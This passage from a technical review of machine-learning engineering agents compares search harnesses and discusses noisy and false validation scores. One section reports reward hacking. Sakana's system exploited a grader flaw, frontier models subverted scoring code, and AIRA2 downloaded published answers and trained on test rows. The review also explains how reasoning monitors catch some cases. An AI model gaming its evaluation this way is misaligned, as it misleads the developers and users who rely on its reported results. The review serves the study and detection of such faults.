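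| Rescore the top *k* candidates at the end | *k* runs in total | Luck in the final choice | Bad choices during the search |
| Combine the predictions of several top candidates | None, if the agent saved its models | Dependence on a single choice | Errors that the candidates share |

The earlier example, in which true quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 0.01, shows how much each extra run improves the selection. The table gives the chosen program's expected lead in true quality over the average candidate, assuming that every new score has independent noise.

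| Procedure | Training runs | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| Score 50 candidates once | 50 | 0.016 |
| Score 50 candidates once, then rescore the top five | 55 | 0.018 |
| Score 50 candidates twice | 100 | 0.018 |
| Score 50 candidates five times | 250 | 0.021 |
| Score 10 candidates five times | 50 | 0.014 |

Rescoring the top five helps nearly as much as rescoring all 50 and takes a tenth of the extra runs. Using those five runs to score five new candidates instead would add less than 0.001. With only 50 runs available, scoring ten programs five times each is worse than scoring 50 programs once, because the agent has fewer to choose from. This calculation treats the candidates as unrelated, but in a tree, more accurate scores also help the agent choose better parents. Repeated scoring is therefore worth somewhat more than the table shows, particularly in greedy search.

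The noise in the new scores must be independent of the noise in the old ones. Retraining the top five with other seeds but scoring them on the same validation rows doesn't remove the luck that came from those rows. The harness would have to use a different split or rows it had held back from the start.

Holding rows back leaves fewer for choosing among candidates. Hu and Tang tested a rule that picked the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule did no better than greedy acceptance, perhaps because each decision used fewer questions. Fresh data are more useful for reporting the final gain. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about six points. Comparisons between agents also need repeated runs. Toledo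 and colleagues found that the ranking of agents can change when there are only a few runs per task, and they recommend at least 10 runs, preferably 20.

The Apple and EPFL team tried three remedies on independent attempts with a 12-hour limit. The table gives average percentile ranks again.

| Version | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
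| Strict instructions on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Fixed split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Common starting program with a sound split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

None of them clearly improved the submitted program. The common starting program reduced the gap the most, but mainly by making the best candidates worse.

The result for the hidden split is the surprising one, since a similar protocol improved results by 15 points or more in AIRA2. The experiment with independent attempts uses the score only for the final choice, while AIRA2 also uses it to choose which programs become parents, so a bad score can affect the rest of the search. A hidden split also leaves less data for training. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* describes it as impractical because a person has to prepare the split for each task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also prepared theirs by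 hand, but expect that agents could do it.

Combining several candidates avoids having to pick one. The final combining stage of Nam and colleagues' MLE-STAR raised its medal rate by six points, though some of that gain probably came from the combined model being better than any single one. The combination can also overfit. A common method adds models one at a time, always taking the one that raises the validation score most. *GeNeX* (2026) points out that each addition is another selection on the same data, so the bias grows with the number of models in the combination and the number available. A plain average of the top few candidates involves fewer selections but can dilute a model that is much better than the others, as MARS found in the cancer-detection task.

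Averaging and rescoring reduce only the errors that vary from one measurement to the next. In the moderation task, for example, a random split inflates every candidate's score, and models that memorise particular rules gain the most. Fixing the random split would make the scores more consistent, and five-fold cross-validation on random folds would make them more precise, but neither would remove the inflation.

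## Changes accepted on a false score

A measured score can be wrong in two ways:

measured score = true score + *b* + noise.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, which varies from run to run, but does not remove the systematic error *b*. In the moderation task, for example, splitting the data at random instead of by rule might add 0.15 to a program's AUC on every run.

If every candidate had the same *b*, their order wouldn't change and the search would be little affected. But when an edit introduces the error into one program, that program's score jumps, the search keeps the edit, and later programs inherit the faulty code.

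### Where false scores come from

One source of false scores is label leakage, in which the model receives information about the answers that it won't have on new data. Nam and colleagues give an example from a Kaggle task about the passengers of a fictional spaceship. When they switched off MLE-STAR's leakage check, the agent built input features from the column it was supposed to predict. The search recorded a rise in validation accuracy from 0.8188 to 0.8677, but test accuracy fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343.

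The harness can also misread a correct result. If a program prints a validation AUC of 0.70 and then a training AUC of 0.99, a harness that takes the last number will store 0.99. Children usually keep their parent's print statements, so the harness will misread their scores too.

A third source is a mistake in the code that computes the metric. Hambardzumyan and colleagues document one from an agent working on the Kaggle competition *LMSYS Chatbot Arena*. The program had to predict which of two chatbots would win a comparison, or whether they would tie. The metric was the log-loss,

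*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the program gave to the actual outcome in case *i*. Lower is better. Giving each outcome a probability of one third yields 1.10, and a score of 0 requires complete certainty and a correct answer in every case.

The agent's program reported exactly 0.0, for the following reasons:

1. The data had one column for each outcome. The program reduced these to a single label per row, but the labels it produced were the names of the columns, although a comment in the code described them as the numbers 0, 1 and 2.
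2. The program then told the log-loss function that the possible labels were 0, 1 and 2.
3. None of the names matched a number, and the function returned 0.0 instead of an error.

In a reproduction of the bug, the function received the same arbitrary probabilities (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) for each of three cases and again returned 0.0. The correct score is 1.20, which is worse than the score from guessing.

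The program ran without crashing and printed a number in the right format. The number didn't depend on the predictions or the data split, so neither a second run nor cross-validation could have exposed the bug. The search accepted the program as its best candidate, although the program's model was unremarkable. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that a greedy or evolutionary search would keep such a program as its best indefinitely. They also report that bugs of this kind destroyed all later progress in some runs, but don't estimate how common such bugs are.

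The agent keeps making edits but stops making progress. Any child that keeps the evaluation code also scores 0.0, so the search can't rank good edits above bad ones. A child that repairs the metric might score 1.05, and the search would rank it as the worst edit of the run. AIRA-dojo's instruction to keep the evaluation consistent is normally sensible, but here it would preserve the bug.

### How a false score spreads through the tree

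A false score can mislead the search even if it isn't perfect. Suppose the sound candidates in the moderation search score between 0.61 and 0.72. An edit then switches a candidate that scores 0.70 to a random split, and the new program scores 0.85 without being any better.

Greedy search applies every further edit to this program and none to the sound 0.72 program. MCTS does little better. AIRA-dojo rescales scores between the lowest and highest so far, so the reward of the 0.72 program drops from 1 to 0.46. Suppose its branch has three visits and an average reward of 0.4, while the faulty branch averages close to 1. With an exploration constant of 0.25, the search would not return to the sound branch until ln *N*(parent) exceeded 17, which takes more than 30 million visits. The exploration bonus can offset a score that is slightly low by chance, but not a gap this large.

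In ML-Master, a program gets the quality point only if it beats the best score in the whole search. No sound program can reach 0.85, so every sound branch then looks stagnant. Inside the faulty branch, each child that restores the proper split counts as a failed improvement, and ML-Master closes the parent after four failures. MLEvolve measures progress within each branch, which protects the other branches at first. Late in the run, however, it draws most parents from the three best programs across all branches, and the faulty program and two of its children can fill all three places.

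Selection by rank limits the effect of a single false score, because a top-ranked program gets no more edits if it reports 0.99 than if it reports 0.73. But it doesn't stop the effect from growing when children inherit the fault. With AIRA2's temperature of 0.2 and a population of ten, one faulty program at the top would be drawn 45% of the time. If three of its children took the next three places, the four together would be drawn 94% of the time. In a population of fixed size, each of those children would also push out the lowest-scoring candidate, which is probably sound.

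Written lessons can also carry the error to other branches. An agent that writes lessons from its results, as MARS does, might conclude that random splits improve performance and use them everywhere. MLE-STAR refines the block of code that changes the score most when altered, and in a program with a data leak, this could well be the block that contains the leak.

The effect on the search inside the faulty branch depends on the fault. The log-loss bug makes all scores equal, so the surviving edits are effectively random. With a random split, some real improvements still raise the score, but so does memorising particular rules. A feature built from the answer is worse, because the search then favours programs that rely more heavily on that feature.

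### Agents that exploit the evaluation

The faults described so far were accidental, but a false score can also come from reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, defines this as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent, and reports explicit cases in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Search makes rare exploits much more likely to matter. If 1% of edits exploit the evaluation, the chance of at least one exploit is 63% after 100 edits and over 99% after 500. A single exploit is enough to misdirect the search, which will select the program with the inflated score and build on it. This can happen even if the backbone model has no intent to exploit the evaluation.

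Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025, accepted some code changes on a false score. The system combined a language model with evolutionary search to rewrite machine-learning operations as faster low-level GPU code. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders could not confirm them. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the code that graded it, which sometimes let it avoid the check for correct results.

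Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, a repost of a press report, adds that one user measured a threefold slowdown, though this is a single second-hand measurement. It also quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results. Repeating a run can therefore expose a false score if the fault depends on the conditions of the run, but it would never have exposed the log-loss bug.

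*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes similar behaviour in models from several developers. The models obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found unusually high rates of this behaviour on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks similar to the ones in this field. When asked, the models recognised that the user did not want this behaviour and disavowed it, so they had not misunderstood their instructions.

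MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that a single exploit now tends to involve more steps, and more complex ones. It cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch many cases, but the other 28% contained no explicit rationale for it to detect.

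AIRA2's external scoring and hidden labels did not prevent shortcuts either. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent research, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. They then inspected all the solution code by hand and found that only six of the 11 results were clean. The other five were:

- On a question-answering task, the agent had downloaded the published answers and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78.
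- On a task about what pronouns refer to, it had trained on the rows that the benchmark used for testing.
- On a programming task, it had used a model that had probably seen the problems during its own training.
- On two tasks about the meaning of sentence pairs, it had started from models already trained to do nearly the same thing.

The last two cases are unfair advantages rather than leaks. Most of the clean results came from predicting molecular properties, where the agent trained its models from scratch. Of the six record results in language and code, only one was clean. The harness had kept the test answers out of the agent's files, but for some tasks they were freely available online.

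### Leaks in MLE-bench itself

Sometimes the fault lies in the benchmark. Chan and colleagues list four MLE-bench tasks whose files reveal the answers. One is the task on pizza requests, and the others involve recognising gestures, locating smartphones and outlining structures in kidney tissue. In the pizza task, a program that uses the leaking field does equally well on the validation and test data, so the search can't detect the problem.

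One less obvious fault is in a speech-recognition task, where the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data, making the test easier than it should be. Chan and colleagues have postponed all repairs until a second version of the benchmark so that existing results remain comparable.

Since April 2025, the leaderboard has had a column for known leakage. A tick means that an entry's developers have said that their agent makes use of leaked test labels. An entry without a tick may still have benefited, since the column relies on disclosure. In April 2026, the top two entries had ticks:

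| Agent | Medal rate | Time limit | Known leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | 24 hours | Yes |
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | 24 hours | Yes |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% | 12 hours | None declared |

Four tasks out of 75 can add at most 5.3 points to a medal rate. They could account for LoongFlow's one-task lead over MLEvolve. Leaks could account for Disarray's 16-point lead only if its agent also used some that aren't on the list. Disarray combines four backbone models, which may explain some of the difference.

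The leaks matter more in smaller subsets. Three of the four tasks are in MLE-bench-30, where together they are worth 10 points. But an agent doesn't always find a leak. According to Chan and colleagues, the leak in the smartphone task makes a perfect score trivial, yet AIRA2 beat only 5% of human entries on that task after 24 hours.

For *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, the Apple and EPFL team repaired the preparation code of four tasks. In three, they removed leaked answers from the files the agent receives. The files for the fourth task, on molecules, lacked the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which the original Kaggle competition had provided. The repairs left the test rows and their answers unchanged.

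The team compared its agent with published systems on the repaired tasks, but compared search methods on the original ones. All the search methods faced the same leaks, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Leaks could still favour some kinds of agent over others, because a coding agent that looks through the files is more likely to find a leak than a model that sees only a short preview of the data.

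### Checking a new best score

A false score does the most damage when it becomes the best so far, so a harness can concentrate its checks on candidates that beat the previous best. In MARS, about a fifth of the candidates did so, and rerunning each of them once would add about 20% to the number of runs.

The simplest check is whether the score is plausible. For example, a log-loss of 0.0 on people's preferences between chatbots is impossible in practice. But large jumps can be real. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, an agent raised its validation AUC on recordings of whale calls from 0.58 to 0.9935 in 12 hours, which was good enough for a gold medal. A harness that rejected every suspiciously good score would have discarded that program, so it is safer to check such scores further.

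To detect a metric bug, the harness can pass arbitrary predictions to the program's scoring code. A sound metric should give a score near chance, while the faulty log-loss would have returned 0.0. This check takes seconds because it requires no training.

MLE-STAR checks for leakage before each run. One call to the language model extracts the code that prepares the data, and another checks that code for leaks and rewrites it if it finds any. Nam and colleagues limit the check to this code because analysing the whole of a long program is inefficient. Their evidence that the check helps comes from the spaceship task, where removing it led to the fall in test accuracy. The check could also do harm by rewriting sound code after a false alarm, and they don't report how often that happens.

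In *EvilGenie*'s programming tasks, a language model judge detected clear cases of reward hacking well, and additional hidden tests added little. Those tasks had pass-or-fail tests, though, and leakage in a machine-learning program is often harder to recognise.

A third check is to rerun the saved program in a clean container. In a long session, an agent can accumulate files and variables that its program depends on without anyone noticing. A clean run exposes this dependence, but it reproduces any bug in the program itself.

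The strongest protection is a grader that the agent can't edit and that scores the candidate's predictions on hidden rows. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that scoring functions must resist gaming, particularly when agents can write and run code. In machine-learning engineering, the grader only has to read a file of predictions. Sakana's task was harder to protect because measuring a program's speed requires running it.

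The table applies these checks to four of the faults described above.

| Check | Log-loss bug | Feature built from the answer | Random split instead of a split by rule | Answers found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary predictions | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| MLE-STAR's leakage checker | Missed | Caught | Missed, unless the split is in the code it reads | Missed, unless the download is in the code it reads |
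| Clean run | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the container has no internet access |
| External grader with hidden rows | Caught | Caught | Caught only if the hidden rows cover unseen rules | Missed |

The external grader can give false scores if the hidden rows are chosen at random. AIRA2 chooses them this way, which would inflate every candidate's score in the moderation task.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* has the agent optimise its code on one set of tasks, then evaluates the result on a more realistic set that the agent never sees. This shows when the measured score has improved without any real benefit. But if the harness used the second set to steer the search, the agent could start to exploit that set too.

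### Removing a fault that has already spread

Once a check fails, the harness has to undo the effects of the false score. The agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* has a tool that excludes a node with an untrustworthy score from the ranking and from submission. The published description covers only that node. Its children may contain the same leak and would then hold the top places themselves, so a thorough correction needs more steps:

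1. Follow the branch upwards to find the edit that introduced the fault.
2. Mark every descendant of that edit, along with any program in another branch that borrowed the faulty code.
3. Recalculate the rewards from the stored scores, leaving out the marked programs. In the moderation example, this restores the 0.72 program's reward from 0.46 to 1.
4. Reopen branches that were closed because they compared badly with the false score.
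5. Delete any lessons the agent drew from the marked programs.

This requires no new training runs, but it can't recover the time spent on the faulty branch or make up for the edits the sound branches never received.

Deleting all the descendants may also discard edits that are real improvements. If the fault is in the metric, the harness can compute the correct scores in seconds, provided it has saved each program's validation predictions. If the fault is a leaking feature, the harness has to remove the feature and retrain the programs, and it would make sense to start with the most promising few.

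A simpler option is to return to the last verified version and continue from there. The agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* can do this because it commits one node at a time as its current answer and keeps a record of recent answers. If time runs out during a repair, it still has a program to submit. The method loses every edit made since the last check, so an agent that evaluates 20 candidates a day and verifies one in five would lose at most a few hours of work. The restored version may still contain the leak if the earlier checks missed it.

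### Harms that the metric doesn't measure

An edit can also improve the true score while making the program worse in other ways. Agents often combine several models late in a run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* found that the share of such edits in its agent's continuous session kept rising until the end. On an AIRS-Bench task about forecasting demand for shared rides, AIRA2 reduced the error from the published 1.19 to 1.07 by combining eight neural networks. The improvement is real, but all eight networks must run for every forecast. A company might prefer a slightly less accurate model that answers eight times as fast.

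MARS gives some weight to running time, but it measures the whole run, which is mostly training, so a program that trains quickly but predicts slowly could still get a good reward.

Code can also be fragile in ways that a Kaggle score doesn't reveal. In the spaceship task, one of MLE-STAR's programs filled in missing values with the median of the training and test rows combined. That works in a competition, where all the test rows arrive together. In ordinary use, passenger records might arrive one at a time, with no test set to include in the median. The leakage checker changed the code to use only the training rows.

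A harness can guard against some of these problems by setting requirements instead of adding terms to the reward. It could limit the time and memory for each prediction and run the program on a single row, on rows with missing values and on rows in a different order. A candidate that failed any of these checks would count as broken, whatever its score. The checks can reuse the trained model, so most would take only seconds.

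## Whether the search algorithm still matters with stronger models

In AIDE, the harness runs the programs and selects which one to edit next. A coding agent can do both in one session, because it can read and write files, run commands and respond to the results. If it chooses well, an explicit search policy may no longer improve the result.

### Greedy search, MCTS and evolution in AIRA-dojo

Toledo and colleagues ran the first careful comparison of search policies in 2025, using single-turn operators. With AIDE's operators, greedy search, evolution and MCTS at exploration constants of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 all had similar medal rates, even though a constant of 0 removes the exploration bonus. They concluded that the operators were limiting the agent's performance. If the backbone proposes much the same edits whichever program it receives, it hardly matters which program the search policy selects.

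With AIRA-dojo's better operators, the policies did differ, but not consistently:

| Backbone | Result | Greedy search | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Any medal | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Silver or gold | about 36.5% | about 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Gold | about 27% | 25.7% |
| o3 | Gold | 28.7% | 30.9% |

With o3, the two policies were about level on medals of any kind and on silver or better.

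Each DeepSeek-R1 figure comes from 440 runs, 20 on each of the 22 Lite tasks. For some agents, results varied about as much between repeated runs of one task as between tasks. If the same is true here, the 2.2-point difference in medal rate between the two policies has a 95% margin of error of roughly 4.7 points either way, so it could be due to chance. The o3 figures are less certain because they come from half as many runs.

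The ranking also depended on when the search stopped. All the agents performed similarly after 10 hours and separated only after about 19. In the 90-hour runs, greedy search took the lead once MCTS began to decline.

The better operators and AIRA-dojo's computing environment both made a larger difference than the choice of policy.

### Chaining coding-agent sessions

Toledo and colleagues tested policies that choose a program for a single call to the backbone model. In October 2026, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* repeated the comparison with coding agents. The Apple and EPFL team kept the time limit and hardware (one A100 GPU) fixed and used GLM 5.2 for most experiments.

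The team first measured how much the coding environment contributes. In one version, the model had to answer with a complete script and saw the error output if the script crashed. In the other, it could explore the data, run tests and debug before producing its candidate. Both versions had six hours. The coding environment made the largest difference in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 gained the most, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 improved. Early releases of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing, while the final releases clearly improved. The team suspects that extra training in coding-agent sessions explains this difference, but did not test that explanation.

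The team then compared independent attempts with three ways of building on earlier sessions: always editing the latest program, greedy search and UCB1. The table gives the difference between each pair after 24 hours on 29 tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Percentile rank | Medal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 over independent attempts | +2.7 (−1.4 to 6.6) | +5.3 (−1.1 to 11.8) |
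| Greedy over independent attempts | +2.0 (−1.9 to 5.9) | +5.3 (−0.6 to 11.2) |
| Latest program over independent attempts | +0.5 (−3.3 to 4.7) | +4.2 (−2.9 to 11.2) |
| UCB1 over latest program | +2.2 (−1.7 to 5.9) | +1.1 (−5.7 to 8.0) |
| Greedy over latest program | +1.5 (−2.3 to 5.2) | +1.1 (−5.7 to 8.0) |
| UCB1 over greedy | +0.7 (−2.9 to 4.4) | 0.0 (−5.7 to 5.7) |

Every interval includes zero. Building on earlier programs may still help, since all three methods that do so had medal rates four or five points higher than independent attempts. But there is no sign that it matters how the harness picks the program to build on.

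One reason is that the three policies often pick the same program. The UCB1 rule gives each candidate the value

rank + 0.75·√(ln(*V* + 1) / (*C* + 1)),

where *V* is the number of candidates in the tree and *C* is the candidate's number of children. The rank runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the best score found by the candidate or any of its descendants. If every session improves on the last, all the candidates share the top rank and the newest has the largest bonus because it has no children. All three policies then choose the newest program every time.

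After a session produces a worse program, one policy continues from that program, while UCB1 and greedy search return to the best one so far. Those two can take much longer to choose different programs from each other. If the first program stays the best, UCB1 selects another only after three failed edits to it. With a six-hour limit per session, the first session and those three edits could fill the whole day, although many sessions finish early.

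The agent can also override the policy. Each session receives its parent's code and a written account of the design, and the agent can refine or replace that design. A poor choice of parent therefore does less harm than in AIDE, where the improve operator allows only one change. These results apply to a handful of large edits and provide little evidence about a search with hundreds of small ones.

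### One session for the whole day

Malena, the team's simplest agent, runs as one continuous 24-hour session with no outer search, and it had the smallest gap to oracle selection. If the agent stops early, the harness reports the remaining time and prompts it to continue. The agent can also check the clock and the hardware and run jobs in the background.

On the same 29 tasks, Malena's medal rate was 6.6 points above both UCB1 and greedy search, 7.7 above always editing the latest program, and 11.9 above independent attempts. All four intervals exclude zero, but those for UCB1 and greedy search barely do, with lower bounds of 0.4 and 0.5 points. Malena's lead over these two in percentile rank could be due to chance.

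The gain may not come entirely from the agent's freedom to organise its own search. Each session in the chained versions could make only one successful full training run, whereas Malena could train as many models as time allowed. It could also keep its saved models and data-loading code available instead of starting each session from a parent's files.

Adding features to Malena rarely helped and sometimes hurt its performance. Automatic reminders of the elapsed time lowered its percentile rank by 5.5 points, perhaps because they distracted the agent. On 14 harder tasks, encouraging it to delegate work to other agents didn't improve its results. Three sessions in parallel did about as well as one, with percentile ranks of 67.8 and 66.5. When the three could send each other messages, the percentile rank fell to 58.9, and the medal rate was 33.3%, compared with 55.7% for a single session. All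 three sessions shared one GPU, though, so the experiment doesn't show what parallel agents could do with more hardware.

### Against published harnesses

The Apple and EPFL team also compared Malena with four published systems on 30 tasks, four of which the team had repaired. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs, and ScienceFlow runs long jobs under a separate controller. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas, which a coordinating agent assigns to other agents to carry out. AiScientist has no search tree; one agent decides what to do next and keeps its records in a code repository and two logs. The table shows medal rates after 24 hours.

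| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena led its closest rival by 15 points, well outside the margin of error, but this was also the backbone with which it did best relative to its rivals. With Kimi K3, Arbor won as many medals as Malena, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist were statistically level with it. With Gemma 4, MLEvolve was ahead of Malena. MLEvolve's lead in medals could be luck, but its lead of 10.5 points in percentile rank (6.4 to 14.7) could not.

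The comparison is between whole systems. AiScientist was Malena's closest rival on GLM 5.2, so its gap to Malena can't be due to a search tree. MLEvolve's results reflect poor selection of which program to submit, as well as search. With GLM 5.2, its submitted programs had an average percentile rank of 54.3, while the best programs in its trees averaged 64.9. Malena's submitted programs averaged 69.7, and its best averaged 71.6. If both agents had submitted their best programs, Malena's lead would have fallen from 15.4 points to 6.7.

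Another concern is uneven tuning, which the team lists among the study's limits, since Malena is its own system. The researchers fixed faults in the rival harnesses and tried other settings for three of them, mostly with little effect. The exception was MLEvolve on DeepSeek V4 Flash. At maximum reasoning effort, the model wrote so much before each answer that MLEvolve completed only 18.5 candidates per run. At medium effort, MLEvolve completed 62.8, and its medal rate on ten tasks rose from 0% to 25%. The team used medium effort for that model and describes the problem as specific to it. MLEvolve ran at maximum effort with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and the study reports no test of a lower setting for those two models, so some of MLEvolve's deficit may come from slow calls.

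The researchers could do only three or four 24-hour runs per task. They also calculated their intervals for these tasks alone, so the intervals don't cover uncertainty about how the agents would do on others. They think the claim that Malena is no worse than its rivals is better supported than any estimate of its lead.

The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, NatureBench, in which agents try to beat published results from papers in *Nature* journals. On 40 of its tasks with GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded in 21.7% of cases, AiScientist in 17.5% and MLEvolve in 10.8%. With Kimi K3, AiScientist was slightly ahead of Malena, at 27.1% against 26.7%. The benchmark lets agents request real scores during the run and counts the best one, which favours systems that request more. MLEvolve made a median of 8 requests, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist.

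Malena also costs more to run, because every call resends the session's growing transcript. With GLM 5.2, its estimated model fees were $12.12 per task, about six times AiScientist's $1.95. But both totals also include a day on an A100, which costs between $24 and $85, so Malena's total cost was only about 12% to 39% higher.

### How the agent searches within its session

If Malena has no search policy, the agent must be making the search decisions itself. The Apple and EPFL team examined the agent's saved code at successive points in each run and found that it usually built one general program early and spent the rest of the day improving parts of it.

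In a task on recognising individual whales, for example, the agent settled on an approach within the first 17 of 80 saved versions. One model turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program looked for the most similar known whales. A small classifier decided whether the whale was new. In the other 63 versions, the agent kept this structure and tried different image models, higher resolutions, new thresholds and combinations of models.

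This is close to greedy search with small edits and has the same weakness. If the agent had committed to a poor approach, nothing outside the session would have made it try another. But the agent can draw on its reasons for each change and reuse its trained models, whereas a search policy has only the scores.

To see whether the agents explored widely, the team had GLM 5.2 label the techniques in each version for ten tasks. Malena began with a mix of data preparation, feature engineering and model design, then shifted towards combining models. MLEvolve's mix hardly changed after the first tenth of a run. Malena and MLEvolve also used a larger number of rare techniques (those used by few runs on the same task) than the other systems. On the retina task, for instance, Malena labelled the test images with its own models' predictions and trained on them as extra data. It did so with both GLM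 5.2 and Kimi K3, while no run of MLEvolve or AiScientist did.

Rare techniques aren't necessarily good ones, and a language model's labels may contain mistakes. The analysis shows that a single session goes beyond standard recipes, but it doesn't show that the session explores as much as it should.

The agent also seems to plan around its deadline. With an early release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, runs with different time limits had different results after the same number of hours, although their instructions were otherwise almost identical. UCT doesn't account for the time remaining, so MLEvolve needs a fixed schedule to narrow its search.

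### Gome: diagnosis in place of ranking

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as Gradient*, argue that tree search wastes what a strong model can learn from each run. A search policy uses the score to decide which program survives. Their agent, Gome, uses the logs, errors and code changes to decide what to change next. It works in rounds:

1. Gome starts four parallel lines of work, each from a different idea.
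2. It runs each line's current program and compares the score, logs and code with those of the best program in that line.
3. A language model checks for leaks and judges whether the change had its intended effect. It can reject a program even if the score has improved.
4. Accepted ideas go into a memory that all four lines share, along with their results.
5. The model lists the current program's problems and proposes an idea for each. It rates the ideas, giving the most weight to likely impact, and compares them with past successes from the shared memory.
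6. The model picks an idea, adapts one or writes a new one, and puts it into code.

At the end, Gome reruns the best candidates with several random seeds before choosing one.

In ordinary optimisation, a gradient gives the direction in which a small change improves the result fastest. Zhang and colleagues compare the model's diagnosis to a gradient and the shared memory to momentum, which keeps an optimiser moving in directions that have worked. This is only an analogy, since nobody can differentiate a score with respect to a Python program, and Gome has no guarantee of reaching a good solution. Gome still relies on scores, because each line keeps its best program so far and compares new ones with it. In practice, it resembles four greedy searches with shared ideas and careful analysis of results.

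The analysis in step 3 can prevent some false gains. On a task about the breakdown of RNA molecules, Zhang and colleagues found nine edits that improved the validation score but worsened the test score. Gome rejected six of them, including one that cut the validation error from 0.69 to 0.29 but raised the test error from 0.27 to 0.64.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether diagnosis becomes more useful as models improve by comparing Gome with a version that used MCTS and with Liu and colleagues' ML-Master. Every agent had 12 hours and one V100 GPU for each of the 75 MLE-bench tasks, and there were two or three runs per model. The table gives medal rates.

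| Backbone | Gome | Gome with MCTS | ML-Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.0% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 26.7% | 22.7% |
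| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 28.0% | 24.0% |

MCTS scored higher than Gome with the three weakest models and lower with the other seven. Many of the differences are tiny, since one task is worth 1.3 points, but the trend is fairly regular. With GPT-5, Gome led MCTS by about five tasks.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the search policy, because the MCTS version also lost the step-by-step diagnosis and the shared memory. In a separate test with GPT-5, replacing the diagnosis with simple error-correction prompts cut Gome's medal rate from 35.1% to 25.8%, which is below the MCTS version's 28.0%. Losing the diagnosis could therefore account for the whole difference between Gome and MCTS. A more useful comparison would give MCTS Gome's diagnosis, but nobody has tested that.

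The MCTS version also had a poor reward function, tanh(*M*), where *M* is the validation score and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If a lower score was better, the reward was −tanh(*M*), and a rejected program received −1. An error of 5 gives a reward of −0.9999, so on a task with errors in the thousands, the best program gets practically the same reward as a rejected one.

The formula does little better on an AUC. It turns scores of 0.98 and 0.99 into 0.753 and 0.757, a difference of 0.004. The exploration bonus, √*N*(parent) / (1 + *N*(*v*)), varies much more. If the parent has nine visits, a branch with three visits gets a bonus of 0.75 and one with two visits gets 1.00. Visit counts would decide nearly every choice between working programs, and the search would spread its edits almost evenly among them regardless of score. AIRA-dojo's rescaled rewards avoid both faults.

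Zhang and colleagues make a broader claim than their results support. Stronger models gain more from analysing their own runs, but this doesn't mean a good search policy would hinder them. GPT-5, the strongest model in the experiment, is also considerably older than GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

### Where explicit search may still help

AIRA2 provides the best evidence for an outer search. On eight GPUs, its evolutionary search led independent attempts by 5.2 percentile points after 3 hours and by 10.8 after 72 hours. This may seem to contradict the finding that how sessions were linked made no clear difference, especially since the two experiments share 29 tasks.

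The difference in computing time largely explains the conflicting results. The Apple and EPFL runs each used 24 GPU-hours. AIRA2 used the same amount in its first 3 hours, and its lead of 5.2 points at that point is within the interval for UCB1's lead over independent attempts (−1.4 to 6.6). AIRA2's larger gains came after 192 and 576 GPU-hours. With that much computing time, an agent that starts over on each attempt discards a lot of useful work.

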